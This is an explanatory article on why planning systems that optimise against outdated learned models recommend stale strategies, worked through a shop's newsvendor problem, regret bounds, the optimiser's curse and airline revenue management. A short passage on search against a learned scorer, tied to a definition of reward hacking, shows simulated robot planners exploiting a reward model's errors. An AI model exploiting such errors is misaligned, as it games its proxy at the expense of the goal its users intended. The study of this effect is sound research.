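# Distribution shift in planning systems: why optimisers keep recommending outdated strategies, and how to detect and correct it

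## What a planning system assumes about the past

A planning system is software that uses a model or policy learned from past data to choose actions by optimisation. It scores the available actions, for instance by expected profit or travel time, and recommends the one with the best score. Retailers use such systems to order stock, carriers to plan routes, and electricity companies to schedule generation. The recommendations take effect after the period the data cover. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to build a system and that of the data it receives in use. After a shift, a system may keep recommending what used to work, with no sign of uncertainty in its output. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a mild case in which a product recommender does well all winter but keeps offering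 Santa hats long after Christmas.

Operations research, statistics, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the training of software by trial, error and reward) all study distribution shift, each with its own vocabulary. Much planning research starts from a premise that rules it out. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes planning as computing an optimal way to act, given a complete and correct model of the environment. The premise fails in the paper's example of a delivery rover whose model comes from cities with temperate weather. Elsewhere, friction, visibility and mechanical stress may differ, and a conventional planner cannot identify which mechanism has changed or why performance has dropped.

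### The planning loop

The loop starts with records of past situations and what happened in each. An analyst or an automated training job fits a model to these records. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, write the model as a function m. It takes features z that the planner can observe, such as the weather or the day of the week, and returns an estimate ĉ = m(z) of something the planner needs but cannot yet observe, such as tomorrow's travel times. An optimiser then searches the permitted actions for a(ĉ), the action that would minimise the objective f if ĉ were correct. Staff or machines carry out the action, the true value c becomes known, and the objective's actual value is f(a(ĉ), c). The outcome is added to the records, someone eventually refits the model to them, and the loop repeats.

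The optimiser receives only the forecast ĉ, not the age of the records behind it, so it processes forecasts from stale and fresh data in the same way, and its recommendations look equally definite. A change in conditions can reach the optimiser only through the update, which organisations have reasons to delay. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) point out in *Deciding When to Decide* that revising a decision may require model validation, regulatory review and changes to other work that depends on it. A decision can therefore stay in use well after the data have shifted, which they call "decision inertia".

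In symbols the assumption is quite small. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, write P for the distribution behind the historical data and Q for the distribution in force when the decision takes effect. The planner wants the decision θ that minimises the expected loss under Q:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, Y)], with Y drawn from Q.

But the planner holds only samples Y₁, …, Yₙ from P, and so minimises their average loss instead:

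(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, Y₁) + … + ℓ(θ, Yₙ)].

With enough samples, this average converges to the expected loss under P. The substitution is harmless if P and Q are the same, but otherwise more historical data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### A shop that orders once a day

Suppose a shop buys a perishable good each morning at 4 a unit and sells it at 10. Unsold units are worthless at closing time. Based on the shop's records, daily demand appears to follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The shop must decide how much to order before it knows that day's demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who faces the same decision.

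Suppose the shop has already decided on q units and considers one more. If demand exceeds q, the extra unit sells and earns 10 − 4 = 6. Otherwise it goes in the bin and loses 4. Writing F(q) for the probability that demand is at most q, the extra unit is worth buying as long as 6 · (1 − F(q)) is greater than 4 · F(q). The best order is the point where the two sides balance:

F(q) = 6 / (6 + 4) = 6/10.

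This fraction is the critical ratio, which Cheng and colleagues write in general form as b/(b + h), where b is the cost of being one unit short and h is the cost of having one too many. The shop should order the 60th percentile of demand. For a normal distribution, that is 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.253 · 20, or about 105 units.

Expected profit at that order is about 523 a day. If the shop could match demand exactly every day, it would average 600, so uncertainty about demand costs it about 77 a day even when its model is perfect.

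### Where the assumption sits

The shop could keep the two numbers, 100 and 20, and work out its order each morning, or it could work out 105 once and pin it to the wall. Reinforcement learning systems have the same choice. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes both options. In decision-time planning, the system runs its model forward from the present state, compares the results of different actions, picks one and usually discards the intermediate estimates. In background planning, the system uses simulated experience from the model to improve a stored set of value estimates well before it needs them, so it can later choose an action with a quick lookup.

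*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, among the decision-time planners. Robots often work this way too, planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first and then planning again. Replanning accounts for changes in the state, but it does not update the model's rules for predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *AdaJEPA* (2026) notes that developers typically freeze the world model (the learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions) once training ends. Each new plan therefore applies dynamics learned during training to current observations, and even small one-step errors can compound over the length of the plan.

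Large retailers have deployed the other version, a trained ordering policy. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) turned historical data into a simulator, trained a policy inside it and tested the policy on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The policy cut inventory by about 12% compared with a newsvendor policy, with no statistically significant loss of revenue. Alibaba's trained policy, described in *DeepStock* (2026), covered all of the company's product-warehouse pairs, over a million of them, by October 2025, and the company retrains it from time to time. The assumption about the future is in the simulator during training and in the policy's weights afterwards, where it is harder to find. A policy that maps stock levels straight to orders need not produce a demand forecast, so there may be nothing to compare with the day's sales.

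A decision-time planner uses a corrected model as soon as it chooses its next action, but a trained policy stays the same until someone retrains it. Many modern systems are hybrids that search a few steps ahead and rely on stored value estimates beyond that. Some also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent continues to train on. Correcting the model in such a system does not update the old value estimates or remove the old experience.

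### What can change

The standard labels come from statistics, where a model predicts an outcome y from inputs x. Under covariate shift, some values of x become more common and others rarer, while the outcome for any given x stays the same. For example, a courier firm that predicts travel times from the weather may have an unusually wet year. A rainy day slows its vans as much as before, but there are more rainy days. If the old records include few of them, the firm now relies more often on its model's least reliable predictions.

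In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each outcome changes while the inputs that accompany it stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms and how common each disease is varies over time. A hospital that allots beds by predicted diagnosis will misjudge its needs in a bad influenza season, even though the symptoms of influenza haven't changed. The shop, which forecasts without any inputs, faces the simplest case, in which mean demand moves away from 100.

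Concept shift is a change in the outcome for a given input x. In planning, the inputs include the planner's own action, and the most important case is dynamics shift, a change in what follows from a given action in a given state. For example, a supermarket has learned that a 10% discount clears its surplus stock, but after a rival starts matching every discount, the same price cut clears almost none of it. Changes in the data do not by themselves establish a dynamics shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that advance one cell at every step. Their positions keep changing, but there is no shift until they begin to move by a different rule, such as at random or two cells at a time.

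Finally, the goal or the constraints can change. Suppose the shop's supplier raises its price from 4 to 7. Demand still matches the forecast exactly, but the critical ratio drops from 6/10 to 3/10 and the best order from 105 to just under 90. Checking forecasts against sales would not reveal the problem. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) similarly warns that after the reward changes, demonstrations of behaviour that was once optimal can mislead systems that learn from examples of success.

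Wibowo and colleagues add two sources of shift. A sensor may start to register the same situation differently, or the same policy may run on new hardware at lower numerical precision and so choose different actions. None of the studies they mapped tested either source. In their experiments and in the published benchmarks they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a system is robust to "distribution shift" in general.

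### How change unfolds

Engineers also classify changes by how they unfold over time. A regime is a period during which the process generating the data stays roughly the same. An abrupt change replaces one regime with another at a single point. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the example of a fraud pattern that changes overnight, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A gradual change happens over a transition period, as when users' preferences shift over several weeks. An earlier regime returns in a recurring change, such as one that follows the seasons or happens at weekends.

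"Gradual" can refer to two different processes, and usage varies. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses it only for a transition in which the old and new processes coexist, and calls a smooth change in the parameters "incremental". For the shop, a fall in mean demand of half a unit a day would be incremental. If the old and new processes coexisted, some days would still bring the old customers and the old demand, while a growing share of days would bring the new. An order of 105 would still be right on the old days, but an average of recent sales would not match demand on either kind of day.

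Fresh-food retail has several of these patterns at once. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) notes that seasonal and climatic trends change demand slowly while a flash promotion can change it in a day, and that most of the literature on learning newsvendor orders from data nevertheless assumes a single unchanging demand distribution. Discarding old data is a less straightforward remedy when patterns recur. Run and Ding point out that age alone does not make evidence invalid, so last December's records may be the best guide to this December.

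### Forecast error and regret

When a forecast misses, the natural measure is the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. A planner's costs depend on something else. Regret is how much worse the chosen action does than the best available one. Mandi and colleagues define it, for a problem of minimising cost, as

regret = f(a(ĉ), c) − f(a(c), c),

the real cost of the action chosen from the forecast minus the cost of the action that a perfect forecast would have produced. A perfect forecast gives zero regret, but zero regret does not require a perfect forecast. Suppose a bag has room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. A forecast of 2.5 and 30 is absurd, and still picks the right item. A forecast of 3.1 and 3 is nearly correct, picks the wrong one and loses 0.5.

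The same can happen with whole models. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) describes a traveller choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on conditions x. The line that fits the data much better puts the switch between routes at x = 4, although the traveller should switch near x = 1. A worse-fitting line puts the switch in about the right place. Liu then raises the uncertain cost by 5 wherever x is below 1. This shift is large by the usual statistical distances, but it doesn't change the best route at any value of x.

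Mandi and colleagues' formula compares the planner with someone who knows the outcome in advance. By that standard even the well-informed shop loses its 77 a day. To judge whether a plan is out of date, Zheng and colleagues use a comparison that a planner could actually match, the best decision under the current distribution:

regret of plan z = E[f(z, X)] − min over z′ of E[f(z′, X)],

where both expectations use today's distribution of conditions X. They also call this the optimality gap. An order of 105 has a gap of zero while demand stays as modelled. Ordering the mean, 100, has a gap of about 2.5 a day.

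Profit is a poor substitute for this measure. If the shop's demand becomes more erratic, with mean 97.5 and standard deviation 30, expected profit falls from 523 to about 469, and anyone watching the accounts would suspect the ordering system. Yet the 60th percentile of the new distribution is still about 105, so no other order would do better. Zheng and colleagues show the same thing with police districts. A boundary that balanced the workload still does so if demand grows evenly across the city, but it becomes suboptimal if demand moves. Performance can also hold steady even though a better plan has become available.

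Over a long period the best plan may change many times. Run and Ding therefore recommend dynamic regret, which adds up the gap at each step between the policy in use and the best policy for the conditions at that step. If mean demand at the shop falls and the order stays at 105, this total grows every day until someone changes the order.

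## How optimising against an outdated model produces bad plans

Suppose mean demand at the shop falls overnight from 100 to 60, perhaps because a competitor has opened nearby, while the standard deviation stays at 20. The ordering system still uses the old mean. Each morning it solves the same problem correctly and recommends 105 units, with a forecast profit of about 523. The shop actually earns about 179, whereas an order suited to the new demand would earn about 283.

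### What the old order costs

The calculation starts with unsold stock. If demand is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an order of q lies z = (q − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number of unsold units is

σ · [z · Φ(z) + φ(z)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. For q = 105 and μ = 60, z is 2.25, so the shop throws away 20 · (2.25 · 0.988 + 0.032), or about 45 units a day, and sells the other 60. Revenue is 599, the stock costs 420, and 179 is left. The same steps give the rest of this table.

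| Mean demand | Order | Expected sales | Revenue | Cost of stock | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (in the model) | 105 | 94.3 | 943 | 420 | 523 |
| 100 (in the model) | 65 | 64.7 | 647 | 260 | 387 |
| 60 (in reality) | 105 | 59.9 | 599 | 420 | 179 |
| 60 (in reality) | 65 | 54.3 | 543 | 260 | 283 |

Daily profit is 344 below the forecast. The smaller market accounts for 240 of this, which no order could recover. The remaining 104 is regret from ordering units 66 to 105. Under the new demand, the 105th unit sells on about one day in eighty, so buying it loses almost its full price of 4. Under the old demand it roughly broke even, so the optimiser still orders 105 units, which is 40 too many.

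### The optimiser's curse

Chosen plans tend to do worse than predicted even when nothing has changed. Smith and Winkler, who named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, illustrated it with three options that all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85 even though the option is worth 0. With ten options the average shortfall would be about 1.54, because a larger set of estimates is more likely to include a large positive error.

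Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, state a general version for a planner that drives a simulated car. Write J(a) for the value the model assigns to action a, J\*(a) for its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) for the model's error. The planner chooses â, the action with the highest J, while a\* is the action with the highest J\*. If the model's error averages zero at every action taken on its own, then

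E[e(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0.

The planner preferred â, so J(â) is at least J(a\*), and J(a\*) equals J\*(a\*) on average. The forecast for the chosen action is therefore, on average, at least the true value of the best action. Since the chosen action's true value is only J\*(â), the expected disappointment is at least as large as the expected regret. In Smith and Winkler's case, every choice is equally good, so the regret is zero and the whole 0.85 is forecasting error.

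A shift adds an error that more old data cannot reduce. Suppose one of the three options loses 3 in value after the analyst has collected the data. The analyst still picks it a third of the time, so expected disappointment rises from 0.85 to 1.85 and expected regret from 0 to 1. A hundred times as much old data would cut the curse from 0.85 to 0.085, but the shift would still add 1 to both disappointment and regret.

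More old data can even make plans worse. If the option whose value later falls by 3 was originally better than the others by 0.5, noisy estimates select it about half the time, while perfect estimates always select it. Perfect estimates therefore roughly double expected regret, from 1.2 to 2.5. The shop's losses likewise come entirely from the shift, because its model of the old demand was exact.

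### Two errors limit the regret

The model may be wrong about thousands of actions, but its errors at just two of them limit the regret. Since J\* = J − e,

J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) = [J(a\*) − J(â)] + [e(â) − e(a\*)].

The left side is the regret. The first bracket on the right is never positive, because the planner chose the action with the highest J. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ e(â) − e(a\*) ≤ |e(â)| + |e(a\*)|.

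Qu and colleagues prove this bound for every realisation of the model, so it holds both before and after a shift and doesn't require the errors to average out. For the shop, e(105) is 523 − 179 = 344 and e(65) is 387 − 283 = 104, so the bound is 344 − 104 = 240. The actual regret is 136 lower, which is the difference between the old model's predictions for 105 and 65. The regret nearly equals e(65) only by coincidence.

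The bound shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a plan. Suppose a courier's planner compares 1,000 routes using a model that is right about all but one, on which a bridge closure has added 50 minutes. The average error is only three seconds, but if that route used to be the fastest, the planner still picks it and the van loses up to 50 minutes. If bad weather instead adds 20 minutes to every route, the average error is 20 minutes but the regret is zero, because equal errors cancel in e(â) − e(a\*).

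Optimisation also makes the damaging case more common than chance alone would, because the planner takes the action with the highest J, and an action's J can be high because the model overestimates it. Qu and colleagues describe how this happens in driving. Records of competent drivers contain few examples of late braking, so a model trained on them predicts its consequences poorly, and a planner that searches beyond the recorded behaviour tends to choose manoeuvres the model overrates. After a change of regime, the model can overrate even an action that appears thousands of times in the records, such as the order of 105.

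If the model's error never exceeds ε for any action, regret cannot exceed 2ε. Neither an average test error nor more computing power can guarantee such a bound. Qu and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and a single clear maximum, their search converges on the action with the highest J. Any remaining regret is then due to the model alone.

### When a model reverses the ranking

The shop's table contains a reversal. The model ranks an order of 105 above one of 65, by 523 to 387, but in reality 65 is better, by 283 to 179. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a formal theory on reversals of this kind. It deals with sequential problems, in which a transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and a given set of policies,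 if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Here J_T(π) is the expected total discounted reward of π under T. This definition adapts the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. For an outdated planner, T can stand for the regime in the records and T′ for the present one.

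By the main theorem, a pair of models is exploitable unless at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem requires the policy set to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, every improvement under one model is an improvement under the other. In that case the two rankings must agree on all policies, which follows from the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies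 doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets contain open sets too.

A finite list of policies contains no open set, so the theorem does not apply to it. Given a reward function and a finite list of policies, under mild conditions there is always a second reward function that ranks some of the policies differently but reverses no pair. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee this for transition models, and leaves open whether any simple conditions would.

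The theorem says nothing about how large a reversal is or whether it involves the policy that the planner would choose. A second result therefore ignores reversals in which either model's preference is no larger than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. With discount factor γ, the planner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. No reversal larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

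H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, the horizon can be up to 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and up to 6 when δ is 0.04. Keeping the horizon below √(ε/δ) is a simpler and stricter rule. The paper proves that H is the best possible bound.

Because δ is a maximum, a single changed transition can make it large even if every other prediction is exact. For example, if a closed bridge makes one formerly certain move impossible, δ is 1 and the guaranteed horizon falls to 1 + ε steps. The results assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward is known and the same under both models. They also describe the worst case, so experiments are needed to find out how often a real planner runs into a harmful reversal.

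### Searching harder against a learned score

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how more intense search affects simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 noisy variants of that policy's plan, scores them, and carries out the first action of a weighted average that favours high scores. Lowering a temperature setting shifts the average from counting all variants almost equally to being dominated by the top-scoring plan, which the paper calls hard search.

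The scores came from a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded clips. To isolate the network's errors, Bakshi and Bose let the planner use the true simulator for everything else. They also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the network's scores.

The imitating policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with a return of 898. Hard search with the perfect scorer raised the return to 1,090. With a scorer trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, return fell from 707 under gentle search to 504 under hard search, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With a scorer trained on 300 comparisons made by a person, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In one recorded failure, the arm moved to a part of the workspace that the data did not cover, and in another it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

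For the drawer, the scorer trained on 500 comparisons passed the standard check, ordering 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own proposals. The held-out pairs came from runs of widely varying quality, while the proposals are all variants of one plan, so the planner depends on fine distinctions that the held-out pairs hardly test. For a simulated hopping robot, the scorer did better on the proposals, where its correlation with the true reward was 0.66, than on the labelled data, where it was 0.08.

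The human comparisons support this explanation. The person could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart, but ranked 97.6% of the others correctly, and these comparisons produced the most accurate scorer on held-out data, at 97%. When Bakshi and Bose used all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the decided pairs, even in their true order.

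The two-action bound also extends to a planner that spreads its weight over many proposals. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across the proposals, and let s measure how far the planner's weights depart from equal weights. The true gain from selection can fall short of the predicted gain by at most σ · s, and no smaller bound holds in general. As in the two-action case, an error common to all proposals does not affect the shortfall.

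For a planner that takes only the top plan out of N, s equals √(N − 1), or about 16 when N is 256. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations, or about 3.3 for the same N. A gain is then certain only if the spread of the errors is less than about a fifth of the spread of the scores. This requirement becomes stricter as N grows, because s grows faster than the top score's margin over the average.

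The evidence comes from simulations with small networks, two human labellers and mostly 10 runs per setting. Bakshi and Bose also found that search always helped in one task, opening a window, where it raised return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Nothing in these experiments changed over time. The scorer was wrong because it had learned from too few comparisons, and the planner exploited its errors. A change of regime can introduce similar errors into a previously accurate model.

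### Studies that found little exploitation

The problem looks milder in two other studies from 2026. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, steered a simulated robot past hazards using a world model learned entirely from logged data. He compared planners that sample many action sequences with one that starts from a sampled plan and refines it by following the model's gradients. All the planners overestimated reward, by about 2 to 2.5. The refined plans were no more over-optimistic than the sampled ones, even though a gradient method might be expected to find the model's mistakes more efficiently. Younger attributes the overestimate to how he fitted the value estimates, which deliberately favours the better actions in the data.

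More search had mixed effects in the same study. On the easier of two tasks, using 128 times as many samples raised one sampling planner's return from 0.87 to 1.15. The other sampling planner's return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and the share of its episodes ending in a safety violation rose from 18% to 26%.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five candidate plans from a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step. Planning raised return from 458 to 531 on a task in which a simulated humanoid runs, and from 2,117 to 4,348 on a reaching task. The planner normally subtracts a penalty for uncertain value estimates, but removing it lowered these returns only to 524 and 4,239. On a button-pressing task, however, the policy alone and the planner without the penalty both did better than the full planner. More gradient steps or a longer horizon also reduced performance in some environments,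 which Spieler and Behnke suggest may be due to an inaccurate model.

Three differences probably explain most of the contrast. One is the source of the training data. Spieler and Behnke's world model was trained on experience gathered by a planner using that same model, so the planner had already acted on many of the model's overestimates, and the data included the actual results. Bakshi and Bose's scorer was trained without any results from the planner's choices. When they replaced half of its 500 comparisons with ones from the planner's own runs, return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

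The amount of data also differed. Younger had about a million recorded steps per task and trained the value estimates only on actions that occurred in the data. *Dream-MPC* also searched much less than the sampling planner it replaced, evaluating the model 15 times per decision instead of 9,216.

The environment did not change after training in either study. The results show that a planner can safely use a learned model while the model is accurate around the actions the planner prefers. If the environment changes, the model can lose that accuracy even though the model and the search stay the same. Refitting the model on the planner's recent experience can restore the accuracy, and robust optimisation can limit the damage until then.

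### Training the model on decisions

If prediction error is a poor guide to regret, one can train the model on regret directly, an approach called decision-focused learning. In the traveller example, it would select the line that puts the switch between routes in the right place, even if another line fits the data better. Liu notes that this helps mainly when the model is too simple to represent the truth, like a straight line fitted to a curve, because it places the unavoidable errors where they do least harm. When the model could represent the truth, it may learn faster with ordinary training, since regret discards much of the information in the data.

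Training a model directly on regret is difficult. In a linear problem such as route choice, a small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the best decision unchanged, so regret is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the decision switches. Gradient-based training then has no direction for improvement, so researchers often replace regret with a smoother function.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) derives the slope exactly for problems with a smoothly curved objective. The slope equals the ordinary prediction error, rescaled by the objective's curvature, without the components that the binding constraints prevent from affecting the decision.

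Suppose a firm must divide a fixed budget of 100 between two projects and predicts the cost per unit of each. Overestimating both costs by 5 does not change the split, so this error gives the model no training signal. If the errors are 5 and 1, only their difference affects the split. With equal curvature in both directions, the signal is each error minus their average, which gives 2 and −2.

Now suppose a new rule lets the firm leave money unspent. The full error of 5, common to both projects, now affects the decision, and the firm invests too little in both. Training had not penalised this error, so the model still has it. Lee and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage in experiments where they changed the constraints, so this weakness need not cancel the method's benefits. But their formula holds only while the same constraints bind. When different constraints bind, errors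 that training did not penalise can affect the plan.

The same trade-off applies to the shop. Its order depends on a single percentile of demand, so a decision-focused system could learn 105 directly. But if the supplier's price then rises, the shop needs a lower percentile, which a system could work out from a stored mean and standard deviation but not from 105 alone. If demand itself falls, decision-focused training offers no protection, because it minimised regret under the old demand.

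### Why random past dates give no warning

Before using a model, analysts usually test it on data they kept out of training, often records chosen at random. Testing a planner's model this way can hide a change already in the data.

Suppose the shop has 400 days of records, and mean demand fell from 100 to 60 for the last 40. An analyst sets aside 80 days at random and fits a normal distribution to the other 320. On average, a tenth of the days in each group come from after the fall in demand. The fitted mean is therefore about 96 and the standard deviation about 23, which leads to an order of 102 and a forecast profit of about 486. On the 80 test days, that order earns an average of about 489, so the model appears almost perfectly calibrated. But the next day, the expected profit from the same order is only about 191, compared with about 283 from the best order.

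The test fails because both groups of days contain the same mixture of regimes. It measures how well the model fills gaps in the past, but the shop needs to know how well earlier days predict later ones.

The analyst can measure this directly with a chronological test, fitting the model to the first 320 days and testing it on the last 80. The fitted mean demand is now 100, the order is 105 and the forecast profit is 523. Half the test days come from the new regime, so actual demand averages 80 and profit averages about 351. Both gaps are too large to explain by chance, and they would be larger over the last 40 days alone.

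Chronological testing also has limits. A test period much longer than the new regime would consist mostly of older data, making the change harder to detect, and a very short one would give noisy results. The test can also detect only changes that happened before the records end, so the model would have passed both tests if demand had fallen the morning after.

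## How a system's own decisions hide or cause the change

Testing a model on the latest records helps only if the records show what happened. The shop records sales, which cannot exceed its stock. Suppose mean demand rises from 100 to 140, with the same standard deviation of 20, while the shop still orders 105. Average sales rise only from about 94 to about 105, because the shop doesn't record customers who find an empty shelf. Profit rises from 523 to 627 a day, so the accounts seem to show an improvement, but an order of 145 would earn 763. This regret of 136 a day is larger than the 104 the shop lost when demand fell to 60, yet it is harder to notice, because the fall in demand left unsold stock every evening.

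Statisticians call such records censored. On a day when the shop sells out, it learns only that demand was at least 105.

### Refitting on sales

Suppose the shop refits its model and treats sales as demand. It now sells 105 units almost every day, so recorded sales average 104.7 with a standard deviation of 2.1. The 60th percentile of a normal distribution with those values is 105.2, so the order barely moves. If the shop keeps refitting, each time on sales made under its latest order, the order rises slowly and stops at 115, which is still 30 too low.

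The same procedure lowers earnings even when demand has not changed. With mean demand at 100 and an order of 105, recorded sales average 94.3 with a standard deviation of 13.4, so the refitted model recommends 98. The shop then sells out more often and records lower sales, so the next refits recommend 94, 91 and 89. The order eventually settles at 75, where the shop earns 440 a day instead of 523. By then the model predicts average sales correctly, so comparing predicted and recorded sales would not reveal the problem.

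Taking the 60th percentile directly from recent sales avoids this decline, but the resulting order can never exceed the largest recent order. If mean demand falls to 60, the order drops to 65. If demand then recovers to 100, the shop sells out at 65 nearly every day and keeps ordering 65, at a cost of 136 a day.

Recording which days sold out helps, because planners can then use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis that spreads the weight of each sold-out day over the higher demands seen on other days. The estimator cannot estimate demand above the highest order ever placed. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated its worst-case regret exactly. When all past orders were low, the regret stopped improving after a few dozen observations, because distributions that differ only above the highest order produce identical records.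 Replacing one of 50 observations with a day of deliberately high stock cut worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

Those results assume that demand stays the same. When demand changes, censoring makes the change harder to see. *Learning When to Restart* gives an algorithm that handles this by testing candidate orders and eliminating poor ones. Over T days with S changes in demand, its dynamic regret grows roughly as √(ST), the same rate as with complete demand data.

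### The spiral-down effect

Airlines face a similar problem when they decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how wrong assumptions about customers can make the number of reserved seats, full-fare sales and revenue fall together over successive flights.

The standard method, Littlewood's rule, resembles the shop's calculation. Let f₁ be the full fare, f₂ the cheap fare and H(ℓ) the probability that full-fare demand is at most ℓ. Protecting one more seat risks losing f₂ for a chance of earning f₁, so the airline protects the smallest number ℓ for which

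H(ℓ) ≥ 1 − f₂/f₁.

The rule assumes that each customer wants one particular fare, but many who would pay the full fare buy a cheap ticket if they can.

Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, adapts an example from Cooper and colleagues. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly. All of them would pay 400, but they buy a ticket for 100 if one is left. The airline starts by reserving all 60 seats for the full fare, which is the best possible policy, and everyone pays 400. After each flight, it resets the number of reserved seats to the 75th percentile of all full-fare sales so far, as Littlewood's rule requires at these prices.

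| Flights | Protected seats | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The first flight records 50 full-fare sales, so the airline reserves 50 full-fare seats on the second and sells the other 10 cheaply. Ten customers switch to the cheap seats, and full-fare sales drop to 40. Whenever the airline reserves more than 10 seats, it sells 10 fewer at full fare than it reserved, because the plane has 10 more seats than customers. The airline cuts the number reserved to the lower sales figure once that figure makes up three quarters of its history, so each cut takes four times as many flights as the one before.

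The error here comes from treating full-fare demand as fixed when it depends on how many cheap seats are available. Censoring is not the cause, since the airline records every customer. Eijken also shows that the protection level can move in either direction, and that the same procedure raises it when there are more customers than seats.

Refitting a model can be worse than leaving it unchanged. In a 2004 conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello simulated a plane with 100 seats, for which the best protection level was 95. The airline's initial model, which ignored flexible customers, recommended 70. When the airline updated that model from its sales, the level fell from 100 to the worst possible level. In Eijken's simulations, a model that allowed for customers switching between fares reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

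### The Lucas critique

The airline's customers follow the same rule throughout, and the model merely leaves it out. People may also change how they behave once they understand a policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this undermined the way governments compared economic policies. Their models had the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables, e random shocks, and θ a set of parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ. But θ summarises decisions by households and firms, and those depend on the policies they expect. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that generates the policy.

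One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + b · (actual inflation − expected inflation).

While average inflation stays at 2%, expected inflation is constant, and each extra point of inflation in the data comes with b more output. This relationship holds only under that policy. If a government relies on it and raises average inflation to 5% to increase output, the gain disappears once firms expect 5%, because both terms in the bracket have then risen by three points.

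Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. A tax credit for investment raises the amount of equipment that firms want to own. He found the size of the effect to be proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d),

where r is the cost of capital, d the rate at which equipment wears out, q the chance that an absent credit will be available next year, and p the chance that a present one will continue. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, a credit that firms believe to be permanent gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after five on average gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, because firms bring purchases forward to catch it. Lucas expected a smaller ratio if firms adjust slowly, but still thought that models treating each credit as permanent could be wrong by a factor of several.

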